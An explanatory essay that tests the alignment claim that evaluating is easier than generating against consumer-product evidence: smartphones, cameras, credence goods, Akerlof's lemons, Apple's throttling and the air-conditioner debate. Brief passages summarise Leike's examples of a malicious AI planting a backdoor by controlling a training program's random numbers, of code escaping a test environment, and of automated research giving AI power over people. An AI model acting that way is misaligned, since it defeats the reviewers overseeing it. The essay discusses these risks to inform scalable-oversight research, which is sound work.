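# Does consumer product choice show that evaluating is easier than generating?

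## The argument from consumer products and how to test it

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Generation means producing something, such as a phone, a proof or a piece of research. Evaluation, or verification, means judging how good it is, or which of several is better. The claim matters because AI systems increasingly do work that their supervisors could not do themselves. If judging work takes much less effort and skill than doing it, people may still be able to supervise these systems. Part of the case for the claim comes from shopping, because nearly anyone can compare two smartphones but hardly anyone can build one.

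A diner who has never baked a soufflé can see at once that the one on the table has collapsed, even though baking one takes training. But the same diner cannot tell from the plate whether the kitchen left the eggs out overnight.

Computer science has an exact version of the gap. Suppose a university must fit 40 exams into 10 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to assign the exams to slots. Programs can skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every large timetabling problem. Checking a finished timetable is easy because there are only 780 pairs of exams, and for each pair that shares a slot, a clerk just checks whether any student is taking both.

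P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some problems, including timetabling, have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find in the worst case.

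The clerk's check is never wrong about clashes, even when whoever made the timetable tried to hide one. But it only covers clashes, so a timetable can pass and still give one student five exams in two days. A shopper has no comparable check for whether a phone is good.

### Leike's case for automated alignment research

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). OpenAI's plan at the time had three parts. The first was to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The second was to have AI systems help people with the rating. The third was to have AI systems do alignment research, and Leike relied most on the claim that evaluating is easier than generating for this part.

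Leike proposed a "minimal viable product", an AI system that could make more progress on alignment than people could alone, rather than a permanent solution to alignment. The system would generate most of the research and people would spend their time evaluating it, so the gain in speed would depend on how much less effort evaluating takes than generating. Leike wrote that the system would not have to be fully aligned, because researchers would have to mistrust its output anyway and discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. The plan therefore relies heavily on the evaluators. Leike acknowledged that automated research needs closer scrutiny than other work, because it would shape the next generation of AI systems and so could be a route for a system to gain power over people.

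The plan also relies on the gap to supply training signals. In recursive reward modelling, people judge an AI system's output with the help of AI assistants, and those judgments serve as the reward in training. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base. A person reading the code will miss subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a line and an input on which it fails, the person can check that claim fairly easily. The hope is to repeat this step, using assistants from one level to help people judge harder tasks at the next. Leike said that this will not work well for tasks that are no easier to evaluate than to generate, so the plan depends on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to generate.

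In mid-2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" group under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to carry out this plan. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the group aimed, within four years, to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike repeated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that evaluating is easier than generating for many tasks, "including alignment research".

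The 2022 essay supports the principle with examples from several fields, including P versus NP and spectator sport, which depends on the crowd being able to tell who is playing well. Employers also spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. On consumer products, Leike wrote that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one, and that this is true for fuzzy qualities (how nice the phone is to hold, how long the battery lasts) as well as for memory and pixel counts. Leike thought the same was true of most technology products, and said this is why people pay attention to reviews on Amazon and YouTube.

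The same paragraph contains a counterexample. Leike wrote that poor products often flood the market where individual buyers find evaluation difficult and governments regulate little. Nutritional supplements may lack the benefits or the dose on the label, or contain contaminants, and finding out takes laboratory equipment. Buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel. The argument therefore covers only some consumer products, and whether it applies to alignment research depends a good deal on whether that research is as easy to evaluate as a phone or as hard as a supplement.

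Leike listed other cases where generating is easier than evaluating. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is yours, and hashing a picture of a dog (scrambling it into a short code by a fixed procedure) is easier than telling whether a given string is the hash of a dog picture. Two caveats are more relevant to AI.

Work made to deceive the judge may be far harder to evaluate than honest work, though Leike thought it might still be easier to evaluate than to generate. In the essay's example, a malicious AI system writes a training program. By controlling only the random numbers that the program uses, the system could plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. A reviewer who did not know about this trick would read the code and find nothing wrong.

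The other caveat concerns evaluating without feedback from the real world. Programmers normally find out whether code works by running it, but if the code may contain something that escapes the test environment, they must review it first. Leike granted that rewriting the program from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Phone buyers rarely face this problem, because they can try phones in shops and a bad phone does not usually do irreversible harm in the first week.

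Leike also said that the examples do "not imply" that the principle holds for alignment research, though they were "gesturing very heavily" towards it. The essay further argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to generate, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find its own. This is a fair point about how much the field depends on good judgment when evaluating research, but it leaves open how good that judgment is. The comparison with human researchers is also limited because they rarely try to hide backdoors from their colleagues.

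### What choosing a phone shows

The slogan "evaluating is easier than generating" combines two claims. One is that judging a thing takes less effort or skill than making it. The other is that the judgment is accurate enough to depend on, including for the qualities that matter most. Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the other. For example, people can easily judge a supplement by how it makes them feel, but that judgment is probably unreliable. A laboratory can judge it better by measuring the active ingredient, which takes more work.

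Leike's figures on academic review show the difference well. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. This ratio of over 80 to 1 strongly supports the claim that evaluating takes less effort than generating. On reliability, Leike cites an experiment in which separate committees judged the same papers and agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers with the highest ratings. Leike called this an incredibly high rate, given how little effort the reviews took.

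The committees' rate of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same papers. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, if they share a taste for fashionable topics or miss the same error in a proof. Leike therefore limited the conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and left aside whether such papers advance knowledge.

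"I can choose a phone but could not build one" fairly directly supports the claim that evaluating takes less work than generating, since comparing phones for an evening is less work than designing one. It provides almost no evidence about how reliably people evaluate, because the fact that people choose phones does not show that they choose well. Testing that requires comparing buyers' choices with a separate measure of which phone was better. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued, using the example of portable air conditioners, that buyers can miss a large flaw in a product they own and use.

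Leike's wording also changes between the two versions. The 2022 essay is about comparing the quality of phones, while in the 2023 talk the easy task is working out which phone "you prefer". Buyers are close to infallible about some preferences, such as whether a phone feels good in the hand. They can't judge as reliably whether the battery will hold its charge in three years or whether the software leaks their messages. The phone example sounds strongest when objective quality, in the sense of performance on standard tests, is conflated with what a buyer likes.

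Even for the cost claim, a buyer's inability to build a phone is weaker evidence than it seems. Building one takes capital, chip factories, patents and suppliers in several countries. An engineer who understood every component still couldn't make one at home, more for lack of money and machinery than because of the intellectual difficulty. Alignment research also has such costs, in computing power, but the argument for supervising it depends on whether people have the skill to follow and assess work they could not have thought of. Phones are a poor measure of the gap between assessing work and thinking of it, because much of what separates buyers from makers is resources rather than skill.

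Ranking options is also different from judging whether any of them is good enough. A shopper can correctly pick the best phone on the shelf even if every phone there has the same security hole. For many purchases, the best available option is all anyone needs. But a researcher deciding whether to rely on an AI system's safety proposal has to know whether it is good enough, and even the best of several proposals may not be.

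### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify product qualities by whether and when buyers can judge them. *Online Reviews of Credence Goods* (2014) traces this classification to Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 separated search qualities, which a buyer can evaluate before purchase, from experience qualities, which a buyer can evaluate only afterwards. The standard examples are clothes, which a shopper can try on in the store, and wine, which a shopper has to buy and open first.

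Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer often cannot judge even after use, with repair as their main example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car whose engine needs only an adjustment. If the garage replaces the engine instead, the car runs and the customer notices no difference. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, explain that the customer can see that the service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary.

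In the repair case, only the seller knows what the buyer needs. Many writers now use "credence" more widely, for anything that is too expensive to judge even after purchase, including the supplement whose contents only a laboratory can measure. The wider sense is more useful here.

These labels describe qualities more than products, and one phone has all three kinds. Its screen size is a search quality. Its battery life on an ordinary working day is an experience quality. Whether the maker's software handles personal data as promised is a credence quality for nearly every owner. Whether people can evaluate a phone therefore depends on which quality they are judging.

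The classes differ in whether buyers can avoid a mistake or learn from it. A buyer who misjudges a search quality could have avoided the mistake by looking harder. A buyer who misjudges an experience quality finds out by using the product, and can return it or avoid the brand next time if they find out soon enough. A buyer who misjudges a credence quality may never learn of the mistake, so years of buying the product may not help them judge that quality.

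In his essay, Leike discusses a hypothetical case of this sort, in which an AI system predicts biology well enough to design a drug but cannot explain to people why the drug works. Its users would have to run human trials, which would miss any side effect that took long enough to appear. Leike accepts that people could not supervise such a system well by judging its output unless there were wide safety margins, but he expects the hardest obstacles to alignment to lie elsewhere.

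### The market for lemons

Poor evaluation can also do damage when nobody is fooled. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for bad cars, shows how with a model of the used car market. Owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so all cars must sell at one price.

In Akerlof's example, put into dollars, cars are worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, with every value in that range equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so a car that its owner values at $10,000 is worth $15,000 to a buyer. If buyers could tell how good each car was and had the money, every car would be sold and both sides would gain.

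If buyers cannot see a car's quality and the price is $16,000, only owners who value their cars at $16,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $8,000 to its owner and $12,000 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $16,000. Lowering the price does not help, because each time it falls, the owners of the better cars withdraw them from the market.

| Price | Cars on offer (worth to owner) | Average worth to owner | Average worth to buyer |
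|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $0 to $16,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| $12,000 | $0 to $12,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| $9,000 | $0 to $9,000 | $4,500 | $6,750 |

At a price *p*, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and so three quarters of *p* to a buyer. That is always less than the price, so no cars sell. The lost gain from trade averages $5,000 a car.

The buyers in Akerlof's model judge the average quality of used cars correctly and refuse to overpay, but they cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so good cars disappear from sale. A survey of satisfied customers would not detect this harm, because it lies in purchases that never took place. Akerlof chose cars because they are easy to understand and did not claim the example was realistic, and real used-car markets do not vanish. The model still explains why sellers have little reason to supply quality that buyers cannot see,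 because a seller who supplies it bears the cost but shares the credit with all the other sellers.

Akerlof then listed institutions that keep real markets going. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. Brand names give buyers a way to retaliate, because a disappointed customer can stop buying everything that carries the name. Chain restaurants offer the same protection to motorists who will never pass that way again, while local people know the area and can usually find somewhere they like better. Licences certify the skill of doctors and barbers. In most of these cases, the buyer relies on an evaluation that someone else has made, or on a seller's fear of losing a good name.

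This complicates the phone example. A shopper who buys a well-known phone after reading two reviews, with a warranty and a right of return, has chosen sensibly but done little of the evaluation personally. We can't tell from the purchase whether the market works well because evaluation is easy or because safeguards such as reviews, warranties and return rights make up for its difficulty.

### Four questions for each market

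Whether a consumer market supports the reliability claim, and how far, depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Who judged? It may have been the buyer, a professional reviewer, a laboratory or a regulator. If a laboratory found the flaw, the case is evidence about laboratories, and tells us little about what an unaided person can see.
2. How accurately did they judge? This needs a standard that is independent of the judgment itself. Sales and satisfaction will not do, because a buyer who never discovers a flaw is satisfied.
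3. What corrected the errors? Possible answers include returns, repeat purchases, lawsuits, recalls and rival firms with a reason to expose a fault. Some errors last for decades because nothing corrects them.
4. Was the seller working to pass the judgment? A star rating or a benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for quality, and a seller may find it cheaper to raise the proxy than the quality. Accuracy on products that nobody designed around the test may not carry over to products that somebody did.

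The usual comparison of costs sets one buyer's evening against a company's years of development, but the company designs the phone once and every buyer has to choose. If ten million people spend three hours each on the choice, they spend 30 million hours, or about 15,000 working years. Reviewers, testing laboratories, standards bodies and regulators add their own costs, though they may save more than they add, since one good test can serve millions of buyers. Akerlof thought the ability to identify quality was scarce enough that people who had it could make a living as merchants, buying from those who knew their goods and selling under guarantee to those who could not judge them. Even with all this included, judging may still take fewer resources than making. This is less obvious for supplements, because filling a capsule with cheap powder costs almost nothing, while finding out what is in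 it takes a laboratory.

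## Smartphones: what buyers judge for themselves and what they take on trust

Buyers can judge a phone's search qualities, such as its weight, in the shop. They can judge its experience qualities only after using it, and they can't judge its credence qualities even then. Other people can judge many of these experience and credence qualities sooner or better than the owner can.

| Quality | When the owner can judge it | Who can judge it sooner or better |
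|---|---|---|
| Weight, size, look of the screen | In the shop | Nobody needs to |
| Ease of use, battery life on one charge | In the first days or weeks | Reviewers who have used the phone |
| Battery wear | After two or three years | Laboratories that charge and drain batteries repeatedly |
| Length of update support | When the updates stop | Nobody for certain, though the maker's record helps |
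| Security of the software | Often never | Security researchers |

Even when owners learn about the qualities that take time to show, they learn late. By the time a battery has worn out, shops have usually stopped selling that model. The owner has learned something about the brand, but its newer phones may use a different battery.

### How widely buyers look

Digital cameras, like phones, have long lists of specifications as well as qualities that anyone can see. In *Zooming In on Choice*, Bronnenberg, Kim and Mela (2016) studied how 967 camera buyers shopped, using browsing histories from comScore, a company that measures internet use. The purchases date from late 2010, according to the Global Network for Advanced Management (2016), an alliance of business schools.

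On average these buyers made 14 searches, looked at about six models from three brands and took 15 days, but they varied widely. A quarter made three searches or fewer, while a tenth made 32 or more. A quarter took no more than about 35 minutes from start to finish. About 40% looked at only one brand and 20% at only one model, according to INFORMS's *Consumers may search online for 30 days* (2016), a press release from the association that publishes the journal. The buyers who looked at only one model did not compare models, at least online.

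Long searches also covered a fairly narrow range of cameras. Buyers usually didn't find the exact camera they bought until near the end of the search, but its features were close to those of the cameras they had seen on the first day. They put most of their effort into refining an early idea.

A narrow search could be sensible, since some buyers know what they want before they start. Mela also suggested that buyers might search narrowly because camera reviews are widely available. If so, reviewers had already explored the options and done much of the evaluation for them, and the browsing records show only the last part of it.

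Buyers may also look at only one brand out of loyalty. Phone buyers have a particular reason to stay with a brand, because switching between Apple's software and Google's Android means moving apps and messages and changing habits. Someone who buys a fourth iPhone may think it is the best phone available or may not want the trouble of switching. So repeat purchases are weaker evidence of good judgment for phones than for, say, bread.

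The camera records are good evidence that choosing takes little work, but they contain no measure of whether the chosen camera was any good.

### Choosing against one's own eyes

The look of a camera's pictures should be among the easier things to judge, since the buyer only has to look at them. In *Specification Seeking*, Hsee, Yang and colleagues (2009) tested whether a number could override what people saw. Their camera experiment used students at a Chinese university, according to PCR's *Study: Consumers confused over tech specs*. The researchers made a sharper version and a more vivid version of one photograph, then presented them as samples from two cameras.

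In an experiment reported in Time's *Swaying Shoppers*, researchers told students that they would never print a photograph larger than the sample, so any resolution beyond what they could see was useless to them. With only the pictures and a description, 26% chose the sharper camera. In another group, the researchers added that the sharper camera had 4 megapixels and the other had 2, and 75% chose the sharper one. When they instead gave the resolution as the number of dots along the picture's diagonal, 51% did.

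Both ways of stating the resolution describe the same two cameras. The sharper one has four million dots in total, twice the other's two million. The number of dots on the diagonal grows only with the square root of the total, so the sharper camera has 2,900 there against roughly 2,050 for the other, only 1.4 times as many. The smaller ratio made a weaker impression.

Students might reasonably have taken a high pixel count as a sign of a better-made camera, which could explain some of the rise from 26% to 75%. But it does not explain why changing the unit moved the share by 24 percentage points. People with stable preferences who understood the arithmetic would have chosen the same way under both descriptions, so the shift shows a problem even without an outside standard of camera quality.

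In another experiment, the researchers gave people two towels, one softer and one better-looking, and 57% preferred the softer one. A separate group first drew a circle for each towel, making the circle larger the softer the towel felt, and estimated the circles' areas. In that group, 83% chose the softer towel. The areas could not have added any information about the towels, because the participants had come up with the numbers themselves.

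Hsee told Time that the camera result amounted to people saying "I don't trust my own experience, but I trust those numbers". In two further studies, Hsee and colleagues found that specifications influenced which product people chose more than they influenced how much people liked a product. This complicates Leike's version of the phone example, in which buyers work out which phone they would prefer. People may know quite well what they like when they use it and still choose something else.

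### Features before and after use

A related mistake appears only once the buyer gets the product home. *Feature Fatigue* (Thompson, Hamilton and Rust, 2005) compared what people wanted before and after using a device. In its three studies, groups of 130 to 190 undergraduates rated digital video and audio players with different sets of features, according to CBS News. In one comparison, students tended to prefer a video player with 21 features to one with seven (*Which Features Increase Customer Retention?*, MIT Sloan Management Review).

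Before trying the simulated players, 66% of participants preferred the model with the most features, but after using one, 56% preferred a simpler model, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2006). Rust advised shoppers to try several products before buying.

Buyers are partly aware of the trade-off. In later experiments, which the McCombs School of Business reported in *Marketers Can Manage ‘Feature Creep’*, people expected products with more features to be more capable but harder to use. Perhaps buyers in a shop give ease of use too little weight, because it is easier to imagine wanting a feature some day than to imagine the irritation of scrolling past it every morning.

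A session with a simulated video player is much shorter than two years with a phone, and some owners may come to value features that annoyed them at first. This kind of error is also fairly benign, because the owner notices it and can do something about it if the shop takes returns. But the 66% figure describes people at the moment of purchase, which is when buyers in the phone example are supposed to judge well.

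### Blind votes on phone cameras

Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer with a large YouTube audience, has run public votes in which people judge phone photographs without knowing which phone took them. His team photographs the same subject from the same position with each phone, using the default settings and automatic focus. Voters see two pictures side by side and pick the better one.

The early editions used a knockout bracket with polls on Twitter and Instagram. In 2022 Brownlee moved the vote to its own website and started ranking the phones by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Every phone has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual chess scale, a phone that is *d* points ahead should win a share of

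1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of them. After each vote the winner gains points and the loser drops some, with bigger changes when the result is a surprise. A phone that beats strong rivals therefore rises faster than one that beats weak ones, and no phone goes out because of one unlucky pairing.

In MKBHD's 2022 blind camera test, more than 600,000 people cast over 20 million votes on 16 phones, as Potuck reported in *Here's how iPhone 14 Pro ranks in MKBHD's blind camera test*. Google's Pixel 6a, one of its cheaper phones, came first, and Apple's iPhone 14 Pro came seventh. The 2023 test compared 20 phones in three scenes (daylight, night and portrait). Google's Pixel 7a won, and Android Central's *Google Pixels and foldables shine in MKBHD's blind smartphone camera test* describes it as the least expensive phone in Google's range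 at the time.

The ranking had little to do with price. The Pixel 7a cost about $460 on Amazon, according to Notebookcheck's *Google Pixel 7a smashes Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra, iPhone 15 Pro*. The iPhone 15 Pro, at about $1,180, came seventh, and Samsung's Galaxy S23 Ultra, at about $1,120, came sixteenth. The ranking did not follow reputation either. Reviewers had consistently praised the cameras on both expensive phones, and Brownlee had given the iPhone an award for the best phone camera of 2023 and the Samsung an honourable mention.

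A German vote from September 2026 had a similar result. Readers of the technology site ComputerBase chose the best photograph of each of 15 scenes and cast 7,469 votes over 13 days, as La Rocco (2026) reported in *Das Xiaomi 17 Ultra hat die beste Smartphone-Kamera*. The Xiaomi 17 Ultra won. The organisers also included a Pixel 6 Pro, a 2021 phone that now sells from €349. It took 8.57% of the votes, according to InternetUA's *Не iPhone* (2026). Apple's current top model, which sells from €1,176, took 7.27%.

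When voters choose one favourite out of nine, a phone that comes second in every scene gets no votes, so that result does not mean people think the old Pixel has the better camera. Brownlee's paired comparisons avoid this flaw.

DXOMARK, a company that scores phone cameras in laboratory tests, reached a different verdict on the same rivals. It placed the iPhone 17 Pro above the Xiaomi 17 Ultra, as Brecher (2026) reported in *Xiaomi 17 Ultra falls behind Apple iPhone 17 Pro in camera test*. In July 2026 the iPhone was also the only phone from outside China in DXOMARK's top ten, according to GameStar's *9 von 10 Top-Handys beim Kamera-Labortest stammen aus China* (2026). But experts and crowds sometimes agree. In a 2025 blind vote by followers of the comparison channel Versus, the Vivo X300 Pro narrowly won the final round, and Notebookcheck had picked the same phone as the year's best for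 photography.

A blind vote is good evidence about which snapshot people like best on a small screen without a brand name, but much weaker evidence about cameras. PetaPixel's *Results From This Blind Smartphone Camera Test Will Surprise You* (2020) quotes Brownlee calling the vote "kind of the opposite of a scientific test". His team found that when two pictures had the same content and brightness, people tended to choose the one with slightly stronger colours. He blamed the iPhone's repeated early exits on its bluish colour balance.

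Voters also couldn't know what colour the subject really was, so they could reward a flattering picture over an accurate one. A maker could try to win by brightening every photograph a little, which would be cheaper than building a better lens.

Social media sites also compress pictures to save data, which discards fine detail and can change colours. In the 2020 final, the same photograph of two pumpkins looked different on Twitter and Instagram, and the votes on the two sites differed noticeably. Viewers can hardly see the benefit of a 200-megapixel sensor in a picture that a website has already compressed. ComputerBase offers the original files through its *Smartphone-Kamera-Blindtest Download*, which solves this problem for readers who open them. But even the originals can't show how well a phone films, how fast it focuses on a running child or how many of its shots come out blurred.

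The disagreement between price, reviewers, laboratory tests and public votes therefore has no single cause. Voters may have been swayed by bright colours, or reviewers may have cared about things that hardly matter in a snapshot. Either way, people cannot all be judging the same quality accurately. Price is also a poor guide to camera quality, and the British consumer organisation Which? reached much the same view by testing cameras in ten settings. Its article *5 best camera phones for perfect holiday photos* recommends five phones that all cost less than £600.

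### Apple's slowing of older iPhones

In camera votes, people can at least see what they are judging. Owners of older iPhones could also notice their phones slowing down in 2017, but they could not tell what caused it.

As a lithium-ion battery ages, it becomes less able to supply a sudden burst of current, especially in the cold or at low charge. A phone that demands more than its battery can deliver may switch itself off. To prevent these shutdowns, Apple released an update in January 2017, iOS 10.2.1, that limited the speed of phones with worn batteries. This was defensible, since many people would rather have a slow phone than one that shuts off during a call, but Apple did not clearly tell owners that it was slowing their phones.

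The evidence came from Geekbench, a program that times a phone on a fixed set of tasks and gives it a score. Its users upload 400,000 to 1.1 million results a month, according to *iPhone Performances and their Batteries* (Poole, 2018), which John Poole, the program's founder, presented to Canada's parliament. Users complained of slow iPhones in September 2017, eight months after the update. Poole's company found no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem.

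In December, a Reddit user called TeckFire reported that iPhones of the same series ran at very different speeds. WHYY's *Apple says it slows older iPhones to save their battery life* recounts that an iPhone 6S sped up again after it got a new battery. This was a simple experiment in which only the battery changed, while the phone and software stayed the same.

Poole then compared the Geekbench scores of iPhone 6S phones running different versions of Apple's software. On the version before the update, nearly all the scores clustered around one value. On iOS 10.2.1, a large cluster remained there, but several smaller ones had appeared at lower scores, as MacRumors' *Geekbench Results Visualize Possible Link Between iPhone Slowdowns and Degraded Batteries* (2017) describes. These separate clusters suggested that software was holding some phones at set speeds. If the processors had been wearing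 out, the scores would probably have spread downwards gradually, whichever version the phones ran.

MacRumors reported Poole's charts on 18 December. Two days later, Apple explained that it was managing the performance of phones with weakened batteries, in a statement quoted in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone* (Gray, 2017). The explanation took about eleven months to come out, even though owners used their phones every day.

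The slowdown was large enough to notice. The repair company iFixit gathered four iPhones, two to three years old and with their original batteries, that scored as low as 40% of Geekbench's published figures. Owners could feel that their phones were slow but had nothing to compare them with. Someone with one ageing phone cannot tell whether the cause is a weak battery, heavier apps, a full memory or newer software, and slowness in an old phone hardly seems to need explaining. Poole pointed out that people might blame the processor and replace the whole phone, when a new battery would have fixed the problem.

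Ordinary users contributed to the discovery. One replaced a battery, and thousands more uploaded the scores that Poole plotted. But they relied on a measuring program, a shared database and someone who knew how to read the results. The method also depended on phones running the benchmark the same way they ran everything else, which some makers' phones have not done. The episode suggests that pooled measurement is a good way to evaluate phones, and that a single owner is poorly placed to do so just by using one.

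### What the judging costs

None of this much weakens the claim that judging a phone takes less work than making one. Apple spends more than $30 billion a year on research and development, although that also pays for its computers, chips and software. Testing one phone thoroughly costs far less. If a full laboratory test cost $100,000, which is a guess and probably a high one, Apple's yearly research spending would pay for 300,000 tests.

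Consumer organisations also share the cost of testing. The Australian organisation CHOICE explains in *How we test smartphones* that specialist laboratories in Europe carry out or oversee its hundreds of tests, using methods agreed by consumer organisations from around the world. Each organisation can then use results it could hardly afford to produce alone.

Judging by crowd takes more time than it appears to. If each of the 20 million votes in Brownlee's 2022 test took five seconds, voters spent about 28,000 hours in total, or 14 working years, on one quality of 16 phones. Most of them presumably enjoyed it, and the total is still tiny compared with the labour that went into designing those phones.

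The comparison makes evaluation look easier than it is, because a large part of developing a phone is evaluation. Engineers drop prototypes, heat them, drain their batteries and look for software faults, and all of that counts as research spending. A shopper can get by with a quick look partly because the maker has already rejected the designs that failed. Counting this work as evaluation would narrow the gap, but it seems very unlikely to close it.

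Smartphones are good evidence that evaluating a product takes less effort than generating one. They also support the claim that buyers evaluate reliably, but only for qualities such as weight, and comfort once the owner has used the phone for a while. A number on the box can change which phone people choose, even when they can see the photographs for themselves. For battery ageing and security, buyers depend on outside testers, pooled data or the maker's reputation.

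## Portable air conditioners: a disputed example of a flaw buyers miss

Owners of slow iPhones could tell that something was wrong. Any harm from a portable air conditioner is harder to notice, because the unit blows cold air out of its front and the harm happens elsewhere in the house. In 2022 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano debated at length how large that harm is and whether buyers would care if they knew about it.

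An air conditioner moves heat from one stream of air to another. A portable unit stands on the floor and connects to a window by one or two hoses. A two-hose unit draws in outside air through one hose, heats it and blows it back out through the other. It cools room air in a separate part of the machine, so the two streams never mix.

A one-hose unit takes all its air from the room and splits it into two streams. It pumps heat from one stream into the other, returns the cool stream to the room and blows the hot one out of the window. Outside air then replaces the lost air by seeping in through gaps around the house, a process engineers call infiltration. On a hot day, this incoming air is warm and offsets part of the cooling. The unit still cools the room overall because the air it blows out is hotter than the air that seeps in.

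### The claim and the reply

Wentworth had looked up the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a one-hose unit averaging 4.7 stars out of five. He later summed up his complaint in *Preregistration* (2022): buyers notice the cold air but do not blame the machine for warm air that comes in elsewhere. Manufacturers therefore have little reason to fix the flaw, although a second hose would be cheap. He called one-hose units "stupidly inefficient" and doubted that buyers would choose them if they recognised the problem.

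Wentworth admitted that he had cherry-picked the example, so it would be weak evidence about products in general even if he were right about it. An error would weaken his argument more than being right would support it, because he had chosen a case that he thought was clear.

Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that one-hose units were only about 25 to 30% less efficient. He pointed to the official US efficiency ratings, which account for infiltration. He also cited Wirecutter, a product review site, which had tested the same machine with one hose and with two and found little difference.

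Wentworth distrusted both sources. His first explanation for Wirecutter's result was wrong, and he nearly changed his mind. It then turned out that Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. Thermometers there would pick up some of the effect, because air mixes, but they could miss much of it in the far corners and in other rooms. Wirecutter had measured roughly what an owner sitting near the machine would feel, so its agreement with happy owners was weaker evidence than it looked.

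### A formula for the lost cooling

Christiano estimated the damage with a simple formula:

share of cooling lost = (outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside)

All three terms are air temperatures, and the exhaust is the hot air leaving through the hose. This air carries out heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. An equal amount of outside air replaces it and brings in heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the share of the removed heat that comes back in.

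With 90°F outside, 80°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, the outgoing air is 50 degrees hotter than the room and the incoming air is 10 degrees hotter, so the loss is 10/50, or 20%. But Christiano had taken the 130°F from an online comment. When Wentworth measured his own machine, the exhaust was only 98 to 100°F, with about 86.5°F outside and 68°F in the room. That makes the loss 18.5/31, or about 60%. Cooler exhaust increases the loss because the machine has to blow out more air to remove the same heat, and more warm air comes in to replace it.

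Christiano and Wentworth also stated the effect differently, which made their disagreement look larger. Christiano gave the share of performance that a one-hose unit loses, while Wentworth gave the improvement from adding a second hose. If a one-hose unit loses 20% of its performance, recovering that loss improves it by 25%, because the gain is measured against the remaining 80%.

| Outside | Inside | Exhaust | Share of cooling lost | Gain from a second hose |
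|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83°F | 80°F | 130°F | 6% | 6% |
| 90°F | 80°F | 130°F | 20% | 25% |
| 95°F | 80°F | 130°F | 30% | 43% |
| 86.5°F | 68°F | 99°F | 60% | 148% |

In Wentworth's rougher model, a one-hose unit feeds the room equal amounts of cold air from the machine and warm air from outdoors, so the room settles halfway between their temperatures. Keeping out the warm air would double the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors.

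### The preregistered test

Wentworth published his prediction and method before running a test, so that he could not pick a favorable measure afterwards. He planned to add a second hose made of cardboard to a one-hose unit he had bought in 2019, and test it with one hose and with two in a bedroom of about 250 square feet. He would measure how far the room's temperature fell below the temperature outdoors. He was about 90% confident that two hoses would make this gap at least 50% larger, and his median guess was that they would double it. Christiano expected the gap to be 33 to 43% larger.

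| Fan setting | Gap with one hose | Gap with two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both men had guessed far too high, as Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). A control run may explain why. With the machine switched off, the room still stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, either because it warmed up slowly or because cooler rooms next door kept its temperature down. Much of the temperature gap in every run therefore had nothing to do with the hoses, which made the hose setups look more alike than they were.

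Wentworth then used the room's temperature in the control run as the baseline instead. On high fan, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, about twice as much. He told readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not planned it in advance.

Wentworth did his control run in the evening, when it was 82°F outside, but most of his testing at 85 to 88°F. One commenter corrected for this and estimated that the second hose improved cooling by about 60% on high fan and 30% on low. Another pointed out that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in heat, so each run should have lasted longer than that. Wentworth's runs were far shorter, and he fitted them around his meetings. The data suggest that the second hose helped by more than 10 or 19%, but they cannot show whether it doubled the cooling.

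Christiano commented that the results barely changed his estimate, but the discussion exposed two gaps in his formula. First, it assumes that every unit of exhaust draws in an extra unit of outside air. After a commenter called denkenberger raised the issue of air that leaks through the house anyway, Christiano concluded that accounting for it roughly halved the loss. Second, the formula omits the moisture in outside air, which the machine has to condense and which could raise the loss by half. His new best guess for a typical case was a loss of 35 to 40%.

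In Wentworth's terms, that means a second hose adds 54 to 67%, more than the 50% threshold he had set. However, Christiano was describing ordinary use, not this particular bedroom. The two ended up closer on the physics than the tone of their argument suggests.

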